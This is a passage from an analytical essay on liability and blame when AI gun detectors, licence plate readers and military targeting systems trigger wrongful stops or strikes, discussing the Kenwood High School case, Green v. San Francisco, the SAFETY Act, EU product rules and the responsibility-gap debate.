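| State school-detection bills | Permit it | Permit it |
| UN police standards | Do not apply | Permit sending officers, who must then judge for themselves whether force is necessary |

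No rule in the table clearly forbids automatic locking. The school district in Sheridan, Colorado, already locks its buildings automatically when a sensor detects a gunshot, and fire codes limit such systems mainly by requiring that people can still get out.

The dispute would be over the request for police. The school would say that its software only passed on information and that officers decided what to do when they arrived. A lawyer for the student could cite the SCHUFA judgment to argue that the score was the real decision, because the officers came expecting a gunman and had no other information. The AI Act would not settle this argument, because it regulates how the supplier designs the system and does not give the student a right to a human decision.

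Even the European rules would have done little for Taki Allen at Kenwood High School, because people took every step after the software's alert, so the decision was not solely automated. Requiring human involvement by law does not ensure that the person involved has current information.

### Approval when seconds count

The main objection to prior approval is that people may die while the system waits for it. At Antioch High School, a five-second review would have lasted about as long as the gunman took to fire three shots, and Baltimore County officials took far longer than that to cancel the Kenwood alert.

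The objection is strong for doors, because a door that locks five seconds earlier can keep a gunman out of a classroom. It is much weaker for police, who usually need several minutes to arrive.

One response is therefore to automate only what people can easily undo. Software could lock doors without approval, but only a person could call the police because of its alert, announce an attack or use force. A named member of staff would have to check the picture within a set time, such as two minutes, along with video from before the alert and any available view from another camera. If nobody responded, the doors would stay locked from the corridor side and the system would call a second reviewer, not the police. Anybody who saw a gun or heard a shot could still call the police themselves.

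This would fit easily into existing law. Article 14 already allows a person to intervene after the system has acted, as does the GDPR's idea of human intervention. But whether a locked door counts as "easily undone" depends on who is outside it. A pupil locked in a corridor with an attacker cannot wait for a reviewer, so the school would need someone who could open a door immediately.

The other reply is to move the approval earlier. Before term starts, the head teacher and the police could agree on the exact conditions under which the system may act alone. They might let it call the police only when a camera and a gunshot sensor raise an alarm within a minute of each other. Suppose a school has 40 false camera alerts and two false gunshot alerts a year, over 180 school days of seven hours. If the errors were independent, a false alert of each kind would occur within a minute of each other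 about once in 470 years.

The errors would not be fully independent, because a falling tripod can look like a gun and sound like a gunshot. The condition also cannot help until somebody has fired, so an alert from the camera alone would still go to a reviewer. But it would alert the police immediately when delay is most dangerous, without sending them out every time the camera mistakes a long dark object for a gun.

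A less obvious drawback of advance approval is that the person who signs never sees the student. They are approving an error rate, so they need to know how many false alarms the system raises for each real gun at the chosen setting, and vendors rarely publish that. The agreement should also expire after a year or so, or whenever the vendor changes the software, since a new version may make different mistakes.

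Advance approval is much harder to defend for force itself. The UN principles require somebody to judge that force is necessary against this person at this moment, which nobody can do months in advance. Axon's former ethics board similarly ruled out standing orders for the company's Taser drone. Mithril plans to ask the local police for permission but not to wait for it in an emergency, which leaves open what happens if the police would have refused. A school could settle that beforehand by agreeing with the police on when pilots may intervene, while leaving the decision to use force in each case to a pilot who can see the corridor.

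## Who is responsible when the system is wrong

Liability and blame are separate questions. A court decides who must compensate somebody harmed by a wrongful intervention, and an organisation can owe that money even if none of its staff behaved badly. Some philosophers argue that a learning machine can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame.

### The candidates at Kenwood

The police stop at Kenwood High School involved almost everyone who could be at fault when a system is wrong. Officers handcuffed four students after an AI system flagged a bag of Doritos as a gun, even though staff had already cancelled the alert. On 17 November 2026 the students sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its board of education, the principal, the executive director of school safety and police officers, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. No court has ruled on their allegations.

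Omnilert wrote the software and knew that most of what it flagged was harmless. The company also controlled the alert messages, and Maryland's inspector general for education found that someone enlarging the picture on a phone could overlook the cancellation. American negligence law requires a company to take reasonable care towards people it can foresee harming, which clearly includes a student flagged as a gunman. Omnilert maintains that its involvement ended once staff had marked the alert as resolved, but its picture of Taki Allen was still on the principal's phone 11 minutes later.

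Omnilert's reviewer knew only what the picture showed and could decide only whether to pass it on. The company's policy is to forward anything that could be a firearm, so the job required the reviewer to pass on a doubtful picture. Employers are generally liable for what their staff do at work, so injured people seldom need to sue a reviewer personally.

The board of education bought the system under a three-year, $2.6 million contract. The students allege that the district configured it to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's reviewer approved an alert, before the district's own safety staff had looked at it. The district knew from two years of records that fewer than 1 percent of these alerts needed police. The district controlled who received the alerts, who could call the police and how much training everyone had. A higher alert threshold would probably not have helped,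 since the software had scored the image at 90 percent.

The district's safety staff made the right decision within two minutes. The students are suing the executive director of school safety even though he helped cancel the alert, so their case against him presumably concerns procedures and training.

The principal had the picture but, according to the inspector general, did not know about the cancellation. She could decide whether to contact the school's police officer. Maryland law protects school board employees from paying damages personally unless they acted with malice or gross negligence, which probably explains why the students allege gross negligence. IBTimes UK reports that she and the school officer exchanged joking messages after the stop. Those messages are weak evidence of what she knew before the stop, though they may anger a jury.

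The patrol officers had a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, and they decided how much force to use. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students allege that the officers also had the picture and did not look at it before drawing their guns. Simpson reports that one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert", and IBTimes UK reports that another said AI "is not the best". If officers knew before they arrived that the tip came from a tool they distrusted, they had more reason to check the tip.

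An installer or a supplier of bad data can also be responsible, though neither was at fault at Kenwood. An installer knows where each camera points and must do the work competently, and competent installation is at issue in the lawsuit over Antioch High School. Bad data led police in Minnesota to surround the wrong car after an entry in the national police database left out two digits of a New Jersey plate. The person who types such a record controls only the record and never meets the driver. Officers may generally rely on what other police tell them, so the law may excuse the officers who made the stop, and the person who made the mistake is in another state and hard to sue.

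### When a stop or a lockdown is a seizure

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable seizures by the government. Police seize a person when they deliberately restrain that person's movement, by force or by a show of authority that the person submits to. Any forced traffic stop is therefore a seizure, and so is a remote slowdown that OnStar carries out at police request. A lender that disables a car on its own initiative is not acting for the government, so the borrower has to rely on contract and consumer law.

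A brief stop requires reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that point to a crime. An arrest requires probable cause, which is stronger evidence. No fixed number of minutes separates the two, and handcuffs, drawn guns or a long wait can turn a stop into an arrest.

Students in a locked-down school cannot leave, because staff have ordered them to stay. Courts usually ask whether a school treated its students reasonably in the circumstances, and a short lockdown after a plausible alert would normally pass. Keeping the doors locked after learning that the alert was false would be harder to defend. Officers who handcuff one student need evidence about that student, even if the lockdown was lawful.

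Victims can also bring the older claim of false imprisonment against private companies. They must show that somebody intentionally confined them without legal justification. A classroom door that still opens from the inside does not physically confine anyone, but an order to stay put can still count as confinement. A pupil locked out in the corridor cannot bring this claim, despite being in more danger than those inside.

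### Green v. San Francisco

The leading American ruling on an unchecked machine match is the Ninth Circuit's *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014). On the night of 30 March 2009, a camera on a police car misread Denise Green's plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750, a stolen plate. The photograph was too blurry to read. Officer Alberto Esparza, who had a suspect in custody, radioed the match to colleagues without saying whether he had checked the plate by eye.

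The dispatcher replied that the stolen plate belonged to a grey GMC truck. Sergeant Ja Han Kim knew this and that Esparza had seen a dark Lexus. Kim saw that the first three characters on Green's Lexus matched, followed her and stopped behind her at a red light, but never read the whole plate. He later admitted that if he had, he would have had no grounds for a stop. At least four officers pointed guns at Green, who was 47 and had no criminal record. They handcuffed her while she knelt, and ran her full plate only after searching her and the car.

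The trial judge ruled for the city, reasoning that Kim had made an honest and reasonable mistake in assuming that Esparza had checked. The appeals court reversed because a jury could decide otherwise. Esparza had never claimed to have checked, the car did not match the truck, and Kim had time to look. The city did not contest that an unconfirmed match does not by itself justify a stop. The court also found that a jury could consider the stop an arrest without probable cause and the force excessive.

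The court did not decide whether Kim had broken the law, and sent the case back for trial. Its decision binds federal courts in only nine western states. The reasoning would apply strongly to the 2024 Toledo stop, because the dispatcher there told the officer that the plate was not the stolen one, whereas nobody corrected Kim. The reasoning is less useful to Joel Feder in Minnesota, whose plate did resemble a record in the national database. His best argument would be that the photograph showed the missing digits.

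Most such cases end without a court ruling. Toledo settled with the driver. In Aurora, Colorado, officers held a woman and four children at gunpoint in 2020 after a plate-reader alert, and the case settled for $1.9 million, a figure also given in a court brief published by NYU School of Law (2026).

### Immunity for officers, limits for agencies

People sue over violations of the federal constitution under Section 1983, an 1871 law. The main obstacle to these suits is qualified immunity. An officer does not have to pay unless the right was so clearly established at the time that any reasonable officer would have known of it. In *Green* the judges refused to grant Kim immunity before trial because it depended on facts that the two sides disputed. Immunity remains a strong protection in other stops. In August 2026 the federal appeals court that covers Ohio granted it to a village officer in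 a case over a traffic stop that did not involve a plate reader, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

Cities and counties cannot claim qualified immunity, but under Section 1983 they are liable only for their own policies and customs, not automatically for what an employee does. Failing to train staff can count as a policy when the need for training is obvious. San Francisco had trained its officers to check each match but had no rule on whether the officer with the camera or the officer making the stop should do it, so each could assume the other had.

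Cities have an incentive to adopt a checking rule whether or not they enforce it, because a city without one risks liability for the omission, while a city with a good rule can blame the officer who broke it, as Toledo did when it reprimanded Officer Wilson. The rule is still worth having, but a city should not escape liability with a rule it never enforces.

The Kenwood students may have a stronger case under Maryland's constitution, because the state's courts hold local governments liable when their employees violate it and do not allow officers qualified immunity. Their constitutional claim against Omnilert is harder to win, since they would have to show that the private company acted jointly with the government.

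### One company sued over a false alarm and a missed gun

Antonyous Henin, the student who survived the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, sued Omnilert on 1 May 2026. He also sued System Integrations, the Tennessee company that installed the system. The software had raised no alert before the gunman fired.

Henin is suing Omnilert for defective design, failure to warn, negligent misrepresentation and breach of Tennessee's consumer protection law, which allows triple damages. His lawyers quote marketing claims of "unparalleled reliability" and detection "before a shot is fired", NewsChannel 5 reports. They allege that Omnilert removed such phrases after the shooting and added a warning about false alerts. The lawyer Timothy Pastore points out in Security Business' *AI Gun Detection on Trial* (2026) that the jury may never hear about these changes. American courts generally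 don't admit later safety improvements as proof of fault, because doing so could discourage companies from making them.

Pastore thinks the failure-to-warn claim may matter most, because it could succeed even if the software worked as designed. Omnilert blames the school district's choice of cameras. Henin can reply that the district might have chosen differently if it had understood how much depended on distance, lighting and camera angle. The district's purchase of walk-through scanners after the shooting gives that reply some support.

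Causation is a serious problem for Henin. The gunman fired for only 17 seconds, so Henin may have to prove that an alert would have come in time to keep him from being shot. A warning that led the district to search students at the door could have prevented the attack, but Henin would have to prove a longer chain of events.

Henin has not sued the school district. Tennessee generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of the fault and lets defendants blame others who are not part of the lawsuit. Any fault the jury assigns to the district would therefore reduce what he receives. Maryland's rule is more favourable to the Kenwood students, because a defendant who shares liability for an injury may have to pay the whole award and then recover part of it from the others.

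Organizations that buy a system can also be sued when it fails. In Utica, New York, where a student stabbed another after a scanner missed the knife, the victim sued the scanner's maker, Evolv, the school district, and the city, whose police operated the equipment. He accuses the district of "lack of due diligence" in buying it, according to Louisville Public Media (2023). After the stabbing, the district had set aside the $3.7 million system and bought much cheaper metal detectors.

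The Kenwood students are seeking compensation, punitive damages and a court order barring the district and the police from using Omnilert until they have adequate checks and training. Their lawyer told WSVN that the case also involves product liability. A single false alarm does not prove that a gun detector is defective, because a detector that never raised one would miss many guns. The students' best evidence of a defect is the inspector general's finding about the message display, which does not concern gun recognition. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, though a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot proceed in 2025.

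Together, the lawsuits could influence where vendors set their thresholds. Suppose a vendor had to pay the full cost of each false alarm, C1, and of each missed threat, C2. It would then pay least by raising an alert whenever the probability of a real gun exceeded C1 / (C1 + C2), which is also the best threshold for the school.

One-sided liability distorts that choice. With the invented figures used earlier for sending armed officers, C1 = 100 and C2 = 300, the right threshold is 100 / 400, or 25 percent. If victims of false alarms recovered only a tenth of their losses, the vendor's cheapest threshold would fall to 10 / 310, or about 3 percent. If victims of missed guns recovered only a tenth, the cheapest threshold would rise to 100 / 130, or about 77 percent. If Henin won and the Kenwood students lost, the results would push vendors towards more alarms.

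### What the SAFETY Act covers

In March 2025 Omnilert (2025) announced that the US Department of Homeland Security had designated its gun detector under the SAFETY Act, a 2002 law that limits lawsuits over anti-terrorism technology. The chief executive's claim that the designation "eliminates third-party liability for the lifetime of its deployment" is far too broad.

The protection applies only to claims arising from an "act of terrorism", which the U.S. Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023) defines as an act that the Secretary of Homeland Security has determined meets certain criteria. The act must be unlawful, cause harm in the United States (with some exceptions for American ships and aircraft) and use weapons or methods meant to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. If the secretary makes that determination, the law has several effects:

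- victims can sue only in federal court, and cannot win punitive damages;
- the seller's total liability cannot exceed the insurance that the law requires it to carry;
- victims can recover for pain and distress only if they suffered physical harm;
- they can sue only the seller, not the school that bought the system or anyone else who used it, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Litigation management*.

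Certification, a higher level of protection, also gives the seller a presumed defence that victims can defeat only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in the seller's application. Omnilert announced a designation, not a certification.

None of this protects anyone in the Kenwood lawsuit, because the incident, which involved a bag of crisps, was not an act of terrorism. It would matter at Antioch only if the secretary determined that the shooting was an act of terrorism. Omnilert also did not announce the designation until two months after that shooting.

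After a gunman killed 58 people from its Las Vegas hotel in 2017, MGM Resorts sued survivors and victims' families, arguing that it was not liable because its security contractor held a SAFETY Act certification. A lawyer who specialises in the act told the ABA Journal that this stretched it too far (*MGM Resorts uses an obscure law*). The Department of Homeland Security said its secretary had made no determination about the shooting, according to Claims Journal (2018). MGM later settled with the victims, so no court ruled on its argument.

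### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable. The victim must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that the company was careless.

Several provisions would help the victims of a system like Omnilert's. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they presume that the product was defective. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and the technology's complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. A maker remains liable for defects that its own later updates introduce. If a product is meant to prevent damage, judges must take into account any failure to do so, which would help somebody in Henin's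 position.

The directive would help less with a wrongful stop. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not an hour in handcuffs by itself. Allen, who has been in therapy, might qualify, while an equally frightened friend who saw no doctor might not. The directive holds manufacturers, importers and certain others in the supply chain liable, but not a school or police force that uses the product badly.

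The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have covered part of this gap. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a user's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. People harmed by a deployer's mistakes must therefore rely on national law, which usually requires them to prove fault.

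### Commanders and states in war

A commander can be criminally responsible for her subordinates' war crimes. Under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, commanders must prevent and punish such crimes if they know of them or have information that should have alerted them. The Cove treats these articles as the legal basis for accountability when an AI system recommends a strike, though it notes that Australia has not published a standard for judging the officer who approves the strike.

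Command responsibility fits poorly if the software chooses the target, because a program is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. The commander would more likely have to answer for her own decision to launch the attack. Lawyers would ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, including what she knew about the weapon's error rate. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake based on bad data may mean that no one is criminally liable.

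A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. International law attributes soldiers' conduct to their state, even when they exceed orders, and requires the state to make reparation for unlawful attacks. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because targeting databases still listed the embassy at its old address. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The United States paid China $28 million for the building and paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families.

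The strike on the school in Minab, Iran, may have been a similar mistake, if press reports of outdated intelligence are right. In that case, holding the state responsible would make more sense than searching for the analyst who failed to update a file. But states often decide for themselves whether to pay compensation, and American law bars lawsuits over the military's combat activities in wartime.

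### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. Traditionally, the maker is responsible when a machine departs from its specification, and the operator is responsible for how it is used. But a machine that learns from data follows rules that nobody wrote and that its makers may be unable to inspect. Neither the maker nor the operator controls what it does, so blaming them would be unjust. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

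Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that decides to bomb soldiers who are surrendering. The programmers may have warned that the aircraft could choose badly, and their work no longer determines its choices. The commander did not order the attack. The machine cannot be held responsible, because nothing we do to it would count as punishment. Sparrow argued that using such a weapon is wrong because just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

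Matthias was right that nobody at Omnilert could have predicted that this bag, at this angle, would score 90 percent, but everyone with access to the records could predict that most alerts would be false. A person who cannot foresee a particular error can still control the consequences of errors by deciding whether an alert leads to a phone call or to sending eight officers. Sparrow's argument applies even less to Kenwood and the plate-reader stops, because people decided to use force each time. It is stronger for a drone that chooses its own targets.

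The usual reply is that there is no responsibility gap, because someone chose to deploy the machine. American law already treats simple devices this way. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld damages against a couple who had rigged a shotgun in their empty farmhouse to fire when anyone opened a bedroom door. The gun shot a trespasser in the leg while the couple were away. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that commanders can likewise be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, because they control whether to use it.

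A shotgun rigged as a trap does what its owner expects, but a detector makes mistakes only some of the time. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller proposed in 2016 that society should set a tolerable failure rate, as it does for bridges. In their view, if a machine fails more often than that, the people who built or deployed it are to blame. If it meets the standard and still does harm, nobody is to blame, and that is acceptable as long as the risk was fair to the people exposed to it. The proposal is sensible, but no public body has set such a rate for school gun detectors or plate readers.

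The decision to deploy a system also doesn't fully explain who is responsible for its errors. In Roseville, California, most plate-reader alerts were misreads, but officers checked the plates and the department reports no wrongful stops from the alerts. Toledo had a similar rule, but its officer ignored it. Both cities chose to deploy plate readers, so the difference in responsibility must come from what their staff did afterwards.

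### Who takes the blame in practice

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, was more concerned that the wrong person would take the blame than that nobody would. In a complicated system, Elish argued, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish called that person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs a crash to protect the driver. One example was the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the criticism fell on pilots who had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

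The Kenwood principal fits this description fairly well. She made the mistake that sent the police, but with so many recipients, so little training and such a poor display, somebody was likely to miss a cancellation eventually, and replacing her would not change that.

Toledo is a weaker example, because the officer broke a clear rule and ignored the dispatcher's correction. Most officers in his place could have avoided the mistake, so it is fair to blame him, but that does not excuse the department, which had no way to stop him from skipping the check. Elish warns against overlooking decisions made higher up, but her argument does not clear everyone at the bottom of blame.

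In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more constructive test of whether people have meaningful control over an automated system, which includes the humans who work within it. Under their test, the system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it ("tracking"). Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for it ("tracing").

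Kenwood failed the tracking condition because trained staff had found no gun and this did not change what the police did. The Minnesota stop failed the tracing condition because nobody understood both the software and the stop. Flock's designers understood that their software allowed partial matches but did not know about this stop, and the officers who made it did not know that the match was partial.

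These conditions are more useful for finding what to repair than for deciding whom to blame. They also don't specify whose reasons the system should track. Flock says police want alerts on partial matches, for example, but drivers would rather police saw fewer of them.

These cases are examples of what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that each can point to somebody else. In San Francisco, Esparza passed on a match that he had not checked, and Kim assumed that he had. But one person's responsibility does not shrink because others share it. Kim could be fully responsible for not reading the plate even if Esparza was also fully responsible for not saying that he hadn't read it. In Kenwood and the plate-reader stops, plenty of people are responsible, but victims often lack evidence of who knew what, and when.

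### Comparing remedies

The table compares four remedies by what each might have changed at Kenwood and in Plymouth, Minnesota, where police stopped Joel Feder.

| Remedy | At Kenwood | In Plymouth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the deployer | The school board owes the students compensation without proof of fault | The police department owes Feder compensation, whoever caused the error | May discourage useful systems |
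| Mandatory logs and incident reports | A record of who opened the alert and the cancellation | Other police forces learn of the faulty record sooner | Organisations may record less if the records help people sue them |
| Compulsory insurance | Money is available for a large award | The same | Insurers need error data that hardly anyone publishes |
| Contract terms | The vendor must make alerts expire and display cancellations clearly | The vendor must label partial matches | Students and drivers usually cannot enforce the contract |

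Strict liability for deployers is a good fit for wrongful interventions because the victim did nothing to cause them and the deployer chose the system. The European Parliament proposed it in 2020 for operators of high-risk AI, along with compulsory insurance and a cap of €2 million for death or injury, but the Commission did not adopt that approach. A school district that had to pay for every wrongful armed stop would have a reason to count them and ask the vendor for a better product.

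Extending strict liability to missed guns would make schools pay for attacks that no detector could have prevented. But limiting it to false alarms would again create a one-sided incentive, this time towards too few alerts. That bias is probably tolerable for police dispatch, since somebody will call the police anyway once shots are fired. It matters even less for locking doors, because a needless lockdown would cost the school little.

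Public reports can change decisions without a lawsuit. The Institute for Justice found only one American jurisdiction, Oak Park in Illinois, that regularly publishes license plate reader errors. In 2025, the village's oversight board found no evidence that the cameras had played a meaningful role in any criminal investigation there since 2022, and the village ended its Flock contract that August. For military strikes, The Cove proposes recording the AI model, its confidence score and the evidence used to verify the target, for commanders to review afterward.

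Organisations may resist keeping records that a plaintiff's lawyer could use. American aviation law addresses a similar problem by barring accident investigators' conclusions from damages trials while keeping the underlying facts available. A reporting system for gun detectors could do the same. The European directive instead gives manufacturers a reason to keep records, because a manufacturer that cannot produce evidence when a court orders it risks losing the case.

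Insurance works best when districts report how often their alerts end in an armed stop. An insurer with those figures could charge careless districts more. Without them, it would charge similar districts about the same, so careful districts would subsidise careless ones.

Contracts divide the cost between vendor and buyer but do not limit what a student can claim from either. Software vendors commonly cap their liability to customers at about a year's fees, which in Baltimore County would be $560,000 for the monitoring service. The public could have to pay the rest of a larger award even if the vendor was mostly at fault. A district has the most power to change these terms before it signs, when it could ask for test results, complete logs, alerts that expire and an indemnity for errors in the vendor's review.
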